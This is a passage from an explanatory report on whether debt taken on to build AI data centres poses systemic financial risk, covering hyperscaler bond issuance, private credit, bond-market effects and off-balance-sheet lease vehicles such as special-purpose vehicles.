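# Systemic financial risk from AI infrastructure debt: bonds, bank exposure and the bailout question

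## How AI data centres came to be paid for with debt, and what makes a debt risk systemic

AI infrastructure debt is the money that companies borrow to build and equip data centres, which contain the computers that AI systems run on, along with their cooling and power equipment. Until about 2025 the biggest technology companies paid for their data centres almost entirely out of profits, so their own shareholders would have borne most of the loss if the investment had disappointed. These companies now also borrow from bond investors, banks and private lenders. Central banks have begun to ask whether a bad outcome for AI could hurt the wider financial system, and this raises the question of whether governments would rescue the borrowers or their lenders.

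Systemic risk is the risk that losses in one place impair the financial system's ability to lend, make payments and insure. Some losses have done this despite being much smaller than many that did not. The difference depends mostly on who lent the money and how those lenders had funded themselves.

### What the money buys, and who spends it

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank and research centre for central banks), uses the rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of a data centre's cost and the IT equipment for three quarters. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking gear generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40 (quoted in *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald's 2026 running tally of the industry's investment).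 A lender who takes over a failed data centre after five years therefore gets a usable building, but most of the equipment in it is near the end of its useful life.

Four kinds of company build AI data centres or pay to use them. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power and use much of it themselves. The Bank of England's 2026 group of hyperscalers is Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller and more indebted companies that rent out AI chips. Property developers construct the buildings and lease them to tenants. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the models and rent much of the computing power they use. A single site can involve all four, with a developer owning the building, a neocloud owning the chips, a hyperscaler signing the lease and a lab as the final customer. Each company's income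 from the site then ultimately depends on what the lab can earn.

Hyperscalers account for the largest sums. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up five companies' plans for 2026 to as much as $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. Without SpaceX, the companies' total is still above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. These figures cover all capital expenditure (spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets), including some that has little to do with AI. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of the $78.7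 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter of 2026 to its cloud business. Spending is clearly rising, though, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies other than SpaceX will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

### The ways to pay

A company can pay for a data centre with retained profit, the earnings it keeps instead of distributing to shareholders. Free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital expenditure, is the usual measure of how much it can fund this way. When free cash flow turns negative, the company has to draw on savings or find outside money.

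A company can raise outside money by selling new shares. The buyers become part-owners, and the company never has to pay them back, but each existing owner then holds a smaller percentage of the business.

The rest is debt. A bond is a tradable IOU that a company sells to many investors, with set interest payments and a repayment date. Rating agencies grade bonds, and an investment grade rating marks a borrower as unlikely to default. Investors' own view of the risk is reflected in the spread, the extra yield a borrower pays over a government bond of the same maturity. Investors can also buy a credit default swap (CDS), a contract that pays out if a named borrower defaults. Its price shows how risky traders think the borrower is. A bank loan also provides borrowed money, but the bank usually keeps all or much of the risk. Bank capital, the owners' money in the bank, protects depositors by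 absorbing losses first.

Private credit means loans made by investment funds and insurers, outside the banks and the public bond markets. The lender negotiates directly with the borrower and normally holds the loan until it matures. Aldasoro and colleagues put the assets of private credit funds at over $2.2 trillion, up from around $100 billion in 2010. They say AI builders like these lenders because a fund can write terms to suit a project whose construction might run late or whose power connection might not arrive. The borrower may be the technology company itself or a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it.

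Data centres can be paid for with profits, shares or debt, and the choice affects who loses money if the investment fails. With profits or shares, the losses usually stop with the owners. With debt, the borrower may default, which passes losses on to the lender. If the lender has also borrowed, its own creditors are then at risk.

### From cash flow to debt

The companies now leading the AI boom used to carry much less debt than other firms. Aldasoro and colleagues say this changed mainly because investment grew faster than the cash available to pay for it. They doubt that new shares could fill the gap, since AI share prices are volatile, investors will buy new stock only for short periods, and selling stock to fund a slow, expensive project dilutes existing owners. Debt spreads the cost over time, and they add that it lets a company match its repayments to the long life of a data centre.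 This last reason holds for the building, but much less well for the equipment, which makes up three quarters of the cost, if that equipment lasts six years.

Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traces the shift to debt financing to the third quarter of 2025, when the largest US technology firms' investment exceeded their operating earnings for the first time. The firms then raised over $100 billion of new debt, Lenzu writes in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

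The exact date depends on whether one compares investment with operating earnings or with operating cash flow. Operating earnings are measured after depreciation, the loss in value of equipment bought in earlier years. Operating cash flow does not deduct depreciation, and builders have to be paid in cash. Lenzu has investment passing operating cash flow in late 2025 as well. That is hard to reconcile with Fitzgerald's numbers, which show Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft with a combined $209 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after investment, over the twelve months to the third quarter of 2025. The difference may be partly because Lenzu's list of major AI firms includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Oracle but leaves out Microsoft. For the four companies together, cash became seriously tight about a year later. Their free cash flow over the twelve months to the third quarter of 2026 was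 $62 billion, down 70% in a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in that last quarter all of the five biggest spenders except Microsoft had negative free cash flow.

None of the hyperscalers is short of money. When Meta's free cash flow turned negative, Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, noted that the company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. Phillips thought it could raise more by selling a new class of shares that would leave its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in control, or by issuing bonds, which would add expense and risk. Four days later, *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), from the small newsletter Second Order by TKN, reported that Meta was selling $35 billion of stock, a figure to treat with some caution. Microsoft made nearly $134 billion of profit in its latest fiscal year. Hyperscalers that borrow today mostly do so to build faster than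 their income allows. They could stop, but their existing commitments may make that difficult. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had promised $924 billion of future purchases, on top of $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations.

Borrowing has grown with spending. Hyperscalers' bond sales topped $100 billion in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and the Bank of England expects them to exceed $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Industry estimates in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) put AI infrastructure spending at over $5 trillion across five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. At the 2026 pace of investment, the $5 trillion estimate now looks plausible.

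Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds had over $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, close to 8% of all the funds' lending, up from less than 1%. They project that these loans will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. About a fifth of the funds had lent to the sector, and the loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's total.

Aldasoro and colleagues also compared loan terms. The average AI loan was nearly twice as large as the average loan in other sectors ($169 million against $90 million), but the spread over the benchmark rate was almost the same (6.2 percentage points against 6.1), as was the length of the loan. Lenders were therefore treating AI companies as no riskier than other borrowers, even though share prices implied exceptionally high profits. The researchers conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or stock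 investors are overestimating the earnings.

A third possibility is that both prices are right, because a shareholder's gains are unlimited if a company does brilliantly, while a lender earns only the interest. A firm with a small chance of enormous success and an average chance of failure would justify both a high share price and an average loan spread. The companies in the loan data may also differ from those in the share price comparison. The loan data cover firms that PitchBook, a data provider, classifies under AI, big data and cloud technology, and the average loan of $169 million suggests that these firms are considerably smaller than the giants whose share prices dominate the market. The pricing gap is a reason to examine the loans more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone has mispriced them.

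They judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate", partly on the basis of comparisons with earlier investment booms. Spending on US data centres and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025, similar to the American shale boom of the mid-2010s and half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com years. The Japanese commercial property boom of the 1980s and the later Australian mining boom were more than five times as large relative to the economy. These comparisons are now out of date, because the four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. Some of that money went abroad, but US spending as a share of GDP must be well above its mid-2025 level.

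According to the same bulletin, growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended. The sharpest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, which had been one of the smaller ones, so a boom's size may be a poor guide to how much growth slows afterwards.

### Why a smaller loss can do more damage

The dot-com bust of 2000–02 is the more comforting precedent. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said the fall in technology shares had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth. Telecom companies had also borrowed over $1 trillion worldwide between 1998 and 2001, much of it to lay fibre-optic cable and buy mobile phone licences, according to Greenspan (2002), then Fed chairman, in *Finance*. Many of these companies went bankrupt. In *Corporate defaults soar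 as credit quality slides*, Standard & Poor's counted 211 corporate borrowers around the world that defaulted in 2001, on $115.4 billion of debt, a record at the time. The next year WorldCom, a telecom company, defaulted on over $23 billion of bonds, and CFO, using figures from the rating agency Moody's, reported that telecoms made up more than half of the year's defaults by value.

The banks came through it well. In the *Quarterly Banking Profile Press Briefing*, Brown (2003), chief economist of the agency that insures US bank deposits, announced that American banks and savings institutions had earned $105.4 billion in 2002, their first year above $100 billion. The recession had been short and mild.

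Subprime mortgages were home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Less than $1 trillion were outstanding in 2007, according to data available at the time, and the potential losses ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Stocks worldwide sometimes lose more value than that in a day without lasting harm. Yet in the autumn of 2008, as Bernanke (2009) described it, several critical institutions failed or nearly failed, activity in some key markets almost stopped, and the world economy went into a deep recession.

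Bernanke separates triggers from vulnerabilities. Subprime losses were the trigger, but the damage came from vulnerabilities already in the system, which multiplied those losses. Four of these vulnerabilities matter most for AI debt.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets, is the simplest of the things that can make a debt risk systemic. Suppose a bank owns $100 of loans, bought with $5 of its owners' money and $95 of borrowed money. If the loans lose 5% of their value, the owners' money is gone. A pension fund that owns the same loans and has borrowed nothing is 5% poorer but can keep operating. Even a $1 loss would leave the bank with $4 of its own money against $99 of loans, and to get back to its old ratio of twenty to one it would have to sell $19 of them. When many leveraged holders sell at the same time, prices fall and everyone's losses grow.

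Short-term funding can force such sales even on a holder whose assets are sound. Before 2008, many financial firms paid for long-term assets with loans that came due within days or weeks. A common type was the repo, a short loan against securities in which the lender advances a little less than the securities are worth. Bernanke calls that safety margin a haircut. A firm that can borrow $98 against $100 of bonds, and then finds that lenders will advance only $90, must come up with $8 at once or sell assets. In 2008 some lenders raised their haircuts and others stopped lending. This process was in full force in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed, and again that September.

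Bernanke gave most weight to how concentrated the losses were. Dot-com losses were spread across many different investors, while mortgage losses built up at a limited number of highly leveraged banks, brokers and investment vehicles that the rest of the financial system relied on.

Opacity made all of this worse. Big firms could not add up their own exposures, especially those off their balance sheets, and outside investors often could not check what was in the securities they held. Lenders who can't tell which borrowers are in trouble have good reason to reduce lending to all of them.

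Debt that leaves the banks is still dangerous if its new holders cannot bear the losses. In 2002, during the telecom bust, the new holders could bear them. Banks had used credit default swaps and similar instruments to pass on much of their telecom risk, and Greenspan (2002), in *Remarks by Chairman Alan Greenspan*, a speech given in London that September, said that losses had moved from institutions with short-term leverage to insurers, pension funds and others with long-term obligations or none. He came close to concluding that debt becomes safe once it leaves the banks. As late as August 2008, in a passage that PBS reprints from the epilogue to his memoir, he was still citing the episode as a demonstration of how well these instruments absorb losses. Within weeks American International Group, an insurer, was in grave trouble because of derivatives that one of its own units had sold. The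 instruments that had spread the telecom losses had helped to concentrate the mortgage losses.

Greenspan also recounted that lenders had thought telecom debt prudent because the borrowers' shares were so valuable that the companies could always sell stock to repay it. Then share prices collapsed, and the companies lost that option just when they needed it. Hyperscalers are in a far stronger position because they have large profits as well as high share prices. The parallel is closer for a neocloud or an AI lab that counts on selling shares to meet its debts.

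The Bank of England's researchers applied the dot-com distinction to AI in October 2025. They judged that a fall in AI share prices would not necessarily have severe consequences for stability, but that debt, hidden or otherwise, could make matters worse, according to the summary in MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published thirteen months later, is sharper in tone. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ("circular" refers to suppliers who fund their own customers) and warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to another, though it notes that the British financial system has so far been resilient. Lenzu worries about an unusual kind of concentration, in which the same insurers, asset managers and pension funds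 hold AI debt in several forms at once, so a general fall in its value would hit them from several sides. These warnings about opacity and concentration leave open how much the holders have borrowed, and for how long.

### Four questions to ask of any AI debt

The two busts suggest a way to examine any particular loan or bond.

1. Who owes the money? A hyperscaler can repay out of other businesses if AI disappoints. A neocloud or a single-project SPV may have nothing else to draw on.
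2. Who holds the debt? This means whoever takes the loss in the end, which may not be the original lender if that lender has sold the loan or bought protection on it.
3. How leveraged is the holder? The same 10% loss is a bad year for a fund that has borrowed nothing and the end of a bank with capital worth 5% of its assets.
4. Can anyone force the holder to sell? Lenders who can demand repayment or more collateral at short notice can do so, and so can investors with a right to withdraw their money.

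Even a very large default can stay contained if the debt's holders did not borrow to buy it and cannot be forced to sell other assets. Suppose a neocloud fails owing $10 billion. If pension funds with no debts of their own hold the loans, pensioners lose some money and little else happens. If the holders are funds that borrowed most of the $10 billion from banks, and the banks can demand more collateral whenever prices drop, the funds must sell whatever they can to raise it, including assets unrelated to AI.

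## Corporate bonds: how much is issued and what it does to the bond market

Bonds are the most visible part of this borrowing, but published totals for 2026 range from $228 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they cover different companies and different kinds of debt.

### What each total counts

The narrowest totals cover only the hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they sold roughly $35 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* (September 2026). For the whole of 2026, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the same five companies. They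 could reach the lower figure by keeping up the pace of the first seven months, about $19 billion a month, but would need to sell about $33 billion a month from August on to reach the higher one. The Bank of England's forecast of over $305 billion, which Morningstar reported, is probably higher mostly because it also covers SpaceX.

Wider totals add chip makers, data-centre operators and other companies that depend on AI. EconoTimes puts investment-grade bonds from this larger group at about $368 billion for the year. Estimates that also include high-yield bonds, issued by borrowers rated below investment grade, range from $570 billion to $680 billion. The often-quoted $599 billion is one of these estimates. EconoTimes calls it a market estimate but doesn't name who made it, so its exact scope is unclear.

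The Federal Reserve has the largest count. Its November 2026 stability report found that debt tied to "advanced computing" had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the same monthly pace, the total would reach around $800 billion by the end of the year. The count includes public bonds and Rule 144A securities, which companies can sell to large institutions without registering them with the US securities regulator, and which those institutions can trade among themselves. It misses part of the private credit market because it excludes placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, which companies sell privately, usually to a few investors who cannot easily resell them.

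| Borrowers | Debt counted | 2026 total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Bonds | $228–296 billion | EconoTimes |
| The same five and SpaceX | Bonds | Over $305 billion | Morningstar, from the Bank of England |
| AI-related companies | Investment grade bonds | About $368 billion | EconoTimes |
| AI-related companies | Investment grade and high-yield debt | $570–680 billion | EconoTimes |
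| Borrowers tied to advanced computing | Public and Rule 144A debt | Over $680 billion by October | Lichtenberg, from the Fed |

These rows can't be added together because the same Amazon bond can appear in all five. The smaller totals also aren't simply subsets of the larger ones. The $599 billion estimate covers a full year, but the Fed had already counted more than that with two months left in the year.

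The estimated market shares differ even more than the totals. The Bank of England's $305 billion is about 8% of investment grade issuance, which EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) specifies is worldwide issuance. The Fed found that advanced computing made up about 31% of investment grade issuance in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, but its figure excludes banks and other financial companies, the market's biggest borrowers. One Dallas Fed count put financial companies at 38% of investment grade supply in 2025. If the same share applies worldwide, excluding them would raise the Bank of England's 8% to about 13%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the Fed's longer list of borrowers and from differences in which countries' bonds each institution counts.

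By both measures, the sector has gone from a minor borrower to a major one in three years. The Bank of England says that hyperscalers, chip makers and data-centre operators together now borrow more in the bond market than the British government does. The French bank BNP Paribas forecast in September that hyperscalers alone would sell about $400 billion of bonds in 2027, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. The Fed puts all outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at over $1.1 trillion. Bonds are only part of what the hyperscalers owe. The Bank of England estimates their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

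### How heavy supply moves prices

Some of the demand for these bonds is automatic. Most bond indices weight each company by the value of its outstanding debt, so a company that borrows more becomes a larger part of the index, and funds that track the index have to buy more of its bonds whatever their managers think of AI. If the hyperscalers' weight rises from 1% to 3%, a €10 billion index fund has to increase its holding of their bonds from €100 million to €300 million. Unless savers put new money into the fund, it has to sell €200 million of other companies' bonds.

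Many investors who choose their own bonds cap how much they will hold of any one company, so that no single default can do them serious harm. A fund that has reached its cap on Meta can't buy more Meta bonds, however cheap they become. Matt Brill, who runs investment grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, called the supply "too much of a good thing". He told the publication Chief Investment Officer that some investors may wait to buy because of these limits and because they have only so much money.

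The caps restrict investors more because, as Lenzu warned, the same investors hold AI debt in several forms. A fund near its limit on Meta's own bonds may also own bonds from a data centre that Meta leases. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues that finding a strong company to back a project may soon be easier than finding buyers who want more exposure to that company. His argument appears in 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), a late-October article on a Chinese financial news site about whether credit markets can absorb AI debt.

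Bond yields depend on expected supply as well as current supply. An investor who expects Amazon to return next month with another large sale at a higher yield has good reason to wait, and when enough investors wait, the yield rises. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management complains that banks and borrowers don't mind offering later buyers better terms, even though this lowers the price of the bonds earlier buyers own. Companies add to the problem by giving little warning of sales. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) summarizes credit strategists' view of AI bond sales as "poorly telegraphed".

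Higher yields may not discourage hyperscalers from borrowing as much as they would other companies. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, asks whether a company that expects to earn 30% to 50% on its AI investment will care about paying another half a point or a point. On a $10 billion bond, an extra point costs $100 million a year, while a 30% return would be $3 billion. Queen concludes that even if the bonds are a good deal now, they will be a better one later. If the companies are wrong about their returns, they will have issued a lot of expensive debt before they find out.

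### Losing money without a default

Hyperscalers commonly sell bonds that run for 20 or 30 years, and the price of a long bond is very sensitive to interest rates. Take a 30-year bond that an investor buys at par, meaning for its face value of $100, with a coupon of 5.5%. It pays $5.50 a year and returns the $100 at the end. If the yield on similar bonds then rises to 6.5%, nobody will pay $100 for it, because $100 now buys $6.50 a year elsewhere. The new price is the value of the remaining payments, discounted at 6.5%:

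- The 30 coupons of $5.50 are worth about $71.80.
- The $100 repayment in 30 years is worth about $15.10.
- Together they make about $86.90.

The investor has lost about 13% even though the borrower hasn't missed a payment. The same rise in yield would take about 7% off the price of a ten-year bond and 4% off a five-year one.

The loss is the same whether the yield rises because governments have to pay more to borrow or because investors trust the company less. An investor who keeps the bond to maturity still gets every dollar promised. The loss becomes a serious problem when leverage or short-term funding forces a holder to sell early.

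Duration is the standard measure of how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates, and investors have to absorb the duration that borrowers sell. In February 2026, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated how much AI companies were adding. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* started from Wall Street forecasts of about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026. Because so many of these bonds would have long maturities, they would carry as much interest-rate risk as up to $360 billion of ten-year bonds. That was about an eighth of the interest-rate risk the US Treasury was adding.

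The estimate now looks low, because the hyperscalers alone should sell more than the $300 billion that forecasters expected from the whole sector. With the later total of $368 billion and the same mix of maturities, the added risk would equal that of about $440 billion of ten-year bonds, or about 15% of what the Treasury was adding.

De Vere and colleagues describe two less obvious sources of the same risk, one of which is interest-rate swaps. Private lenders usually charge a floating rate, which moves with the market, while a data-centre owner generally wants a fixed one. The owner can get it through a swap, a contract in which it pays a fixed rate and receives a floating rate that covers the interest on its loan. The other party to the swap is then in much the same position as the owner of a long bond. Market participants told the Dallas researchers that such swaps may have added the equivalent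 of $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

Tech bonds may also add interest-rate risk to the market by displacing bank bonds. A bank that sells a fixed-rate bond typically uses a swap to turn it into floating-rate debt, which takes back the interest-rate risk the bond passed to investors. Tech companies mostly keep their fixed rates, so if a tech bond replaces a bank bond of the same size, investors have more interest-rate risk to absorb.

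The Dallas researchers looked for evidence of these effects in market prices. Heavy sales of Treasury bonds should raise Treasury yields relative to swap rates, while heavy use of swaps by AI borrowers should do the reverse. Both should raise 30-year yields relative to ten-year yields. The researchers measured how strongly each gap responded to the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. They used three measures of the term premium. The gap between 30-year and ten-year yields had become more responsive on all three. The gap between Treasury yields and swap rates had become less responsive on two and slightly more responsive on the third.

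This pattern is consistent with AI borrowing, but the evidence is indirect. Other changes in the demand for swaps could also produce it, and the researchers did not test for them.

### Competition with governments

A pension fund that needs safe income in 2050 can buy a 30-year Treasury bond or a 30-year Microsoft bond. If it buys the Microsoft bond, the Treasury must find another lender and may have to pay a higher interest rate. The Bank of England says AI investment "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates" (rates adjusted for inflation). Higher real rates would make borrowing more expensive for governments, households and companies not involved in AI.

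Nobody has shown how large the effect is. *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that experts disagree about it, even as insurers and pension funds move into tech debt. High yields also have other good explanations. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes the considerable rise in long-term yields to higher inflation and growing worries about government finances, with central banks raising rates in response to an energy shock. The Bank of England says higher yields in Britain mainly reflect expectations about its own policy rate. AI companies are adding about an eighth as much long-term debt as the Treasury, which is enough to matter at the margin, but governments are still adding far more.

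### A smaller market with the same borrowers

The euro bond market offers an early example of what happens when hyperscalers enter a new bond market. In *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) found that American tech giants had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August. That was slightly over 1% of the main indices, but the same companies accounted for nearly 10% of new euro bonds from non-financial companies. Index weights reflect years of past borrowing, so the tech companies' weight will keep rising if they keep issuing at this rate. Amazon and Alphabet were the year's largest non-financial issuers, and one Amazon deal was the largest ever in that market.

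European investors had reasons to welcome hyperscalers' bonds. Most companies in the euro market are rated between A and BBB, the lower part of investment grade, while hyperscalers are often rated AA- or better. European tech bonds are scarce, and so are very long corporate bonds. Hyperscalers' bonds accounted for 15% of the growth in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, and demand was especially strong among insurers and pension funds.

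Duquerroy and colleagues then looked for harm to other borrowers and found little. After the middle of the year, investors' orders for new hyperscaler bonds began to slip relative to the amount on offer, and the companies' spreads widened whenever they announced more spending. Orders for bonds from euro area companies stayed strong. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same day as a hyperscaler, but this is weak evidence that they can't borrow. The team thought a larger wave of hyperscaler bonds could still raise borrowing costs for everyone, and noted that credit ratings depend on assumptions about AI revenue that may be wrong.

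The ECB sounded more worried when it returned to the subject in November in *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026). The paper's abstract, on the ECB's page for *Anne Duquerroy*, emphasizes concentration among the longest bonds, where a few hyperscalers have quickly gained a large share. These companies will have to replace their servers several times before those bonds mature, using money they haven't yet earned or borrowed.

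The November analysis also found that European credit spreads now move more closely with American share prices. European funds that bought corporate bonds partly as protection against a fall in US tech shares are therefore less protected than before. Insurers and pension funds seem to hold more hyperscaler debt than its weight in the market implies. The ECB's researchers call the excess modest and their evidence early, so it is more a reason to watch these investors than a sign that they are in trouble.

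### Strong borrowers in the autumn of 2026

Hyperscaler debt had begun to lose value against other corporate bonds before October. In September, Queen told *Chief Investment Officer* that some bonds from hyperscaler-type companies rated AA or A were trading as if they were rated BBB or BB, the highest junk rating. Most other investment grade spreads were unusually tight at the time, and Queen called the contrast "a tale of two markets".

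The cost of insuring debt with credit default swaps then rose sharply. In the second half of October it reached records for Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta, according to 金融界. For several companies, including Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle, it rose to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers. Investment grade tech bonds yielded about 6% on average, about 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. At a 6% yield, a 30-year bond sold at par in October 2025 with a 4.6% coupon would be worth about 81 cents on the dollar.

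Government yields also rose over the year, so only part of the 1.4-point rise reflects lost confidence in the companies. A record price for default insurance can still imply a small chance of default. If insurance costs 1.2% of the debt each year, and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the seller breaks even at a default risk of 2% a year. The actual risk is probably lower, since sellers want a profit for taking it on.

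Banks with large AI loans also buy this insurance to protect themselves, and their purchases can raise the price without any bad news about the borrower. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the price rose because of the hyperscalers' finances, since insurance on banks' own debt had not become more expensive. Steady prices for banks rule out a general scare, but a rush by banks to hedge their loans to the hyperscalers could still raise the price of insurance on those companies alone.

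Tech giants could still borrow, raising tens of billions of dollars in the last full week of October, and Citadel Securities was not forecasting a credit crunch. The wider market was calm. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report, investment grade spreads had changed little since the Fed's previous report and high-yield spreads had widened slightly, but both were below their long-run medians. The Fed's data stop on October 28, so they cover the October strain but not November's fall in tech shares. Even after that fall, the Bank of England judged that spillovers to other markets had been limited.

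### Weak borrowers in the same months

Borrowing had become expensive and sometimes difficult for companies without a hyperscaler's credit rating. An article in 金融界 counted at least 18 data-centre financings in the junk bond and leveraged loan markets with yields of 10% or more. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a bigger discount and more interest to place a $5 billion loan for the neocloud Volta Infrastructure Holdings, which pushed the loan's yield above 11%. More than 30 bankers, asset managers and others involved in recent deals were interviewed for the article, and all said that raising money was clearly harder than a few months earlier.

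Yields rose even on the safest data-centre bonds. Some owners borrow through asset-backed securities, bonds that investors expect to be repaid from the rent on particular buildings. Carolyn Campbell, who follows this market at Morgan Stanley, said yields on the top-rated ones had risen from under 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7%. Owners have usually fixed their rents in long leases, so they can't raise them to cover higher interest. Campbell thought such bonds would be much harder to sell once yields approached 8%. Sales of these and similar mortgage-backed bonds came to about $22 billion by October, about level with the same period of 2025, although AI borrowing as a whole rose sharply.

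Investors had also started to refuse deals whatever the interest rate. The investment firm KKR was avoiding data centres in remote places because it worried that nobody else would want the buildings when the leases ended. Its rival Carlyle had turned down several recent transactions. Refusals are more worrying than wide spreads because a company that borrows at 11% can still finish its data centre if the project earns enough, while one that finds no lender may have to stop partway through construction.

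### Profits and orders

The strong companies can easily afford the interest for now. If the hyperscalers paid 6% on all $305 billion of their 2026 bonds, they would owe about $18 billion a year, and Microsoft's latest annual profit was seven times that. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects the debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI firms to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Interest on $800 billion would be $48 billion a year at 6%, which is more than the firms pay on most of their older debt. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank argues that fears about credit quality may be overblown, since much of the debt comes from companies with low leverage and rising earnings.

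This argument is strong for Microsoft but weaker for Oracle, because Oracle's lenders have no claim on Microsoft's profits. Traders also treat the price of insuring Oracle's debt as a gauge of how risky the whole AI boom is. The argument is most convincing over the next few years, but many of the bonds run for decades.

Weaker borrowers rely more on their order books, the contracts that customers have already signed. The value of a long contract, even one with a hyperscaler or an AI lab, depends partly on whether the customer can leave if the project is late. One hedge fund rejected a data-centre deal after finding that the other party could walk away if the project ran more than three months late. A law partner who works on such financings had seen contracts that let the customer leave after a delay of 180 days. Investors became more alert to these clauses after September, when Oracle sought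 to delay its payments on a large project in New Mexico that was running late. It invoked force majeure, a clause for events outside a company's control. Big construction projects often run late, so an order book with such exit rights is worth less than its headline total.

Diversifying into other industries protects bondholders less than it seems to. Brill points out that AI spending has also helped banks, utilities and industrial companies, and says nobody really knows how creditworthy they would be without it. An investor who limits hyperscaler bonds and puts the rest into the utilities that power the data centres and the manufacturers that equip them could still lose money on all of them at once.

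## Off-balance-sheet vehicles: leases, guarantees and the Hyperion deal

A hyperscaler can get a data centre built without selling any bonds of its own. A special-purpose vehicle borrows the money and rents the finished site to the hyperscaler, whose promise to pay rent reassures lenders. The hyperscaler's accounts may show neither the vehicle's debt nor most of the future rent.

*Building AI on credit*, a BIS bulletin published in October (Eren, 2026), reports that a rising share of AI investment relies on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. In March, bankers were already calling such vehicles the go-to choice for data-centre deals (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which was off their balance sheets.

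Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, attributes the shift to the cost of the AI buildout. The March 2026 version of his paper projected that the American buildout would cost about 2.8% of GDP a year, more than the railways did on average between 1865 and 1890. A later version, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout*, puts the figure at 3.6%. Even the largest technology companies would struggle to pay for that without changing how investors value them.

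### How a vehicle borrows and repays

The details differ from deal to deal, but the BIS describes a common structure, which works roughly like this:

1. A group of sponsors, usually investment funds, sets up the vehicle and puts in some equity. The hyperscaler typically keeps a minority stake.
2. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, or agrees to buy the site's computing capacity. It may also give guarantees.
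3. The vehicle shows these contracts to lenders and borrows against them, generally by selling debt privately to a small number of investors.
4. The vehicle spends the money on the building, power supply and cooling. The tenant normally buys the servers itself.
5. Once the site opens, the tenant pays rent. The vehicle covers its running costs, pays its lenders their interest and some of the principal, and passes anything left over to its owners.

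Lawyers design the vehicle to be "bankruptcy-remote". If the hyperscaler went bankrupt, its creditors could not simply seize the data centre. If the vehicle went bankrupt, its lenders could claim from the hyperscaler only what it had promised in the lease and guarantees, so their protection depends on the wording of those promises.

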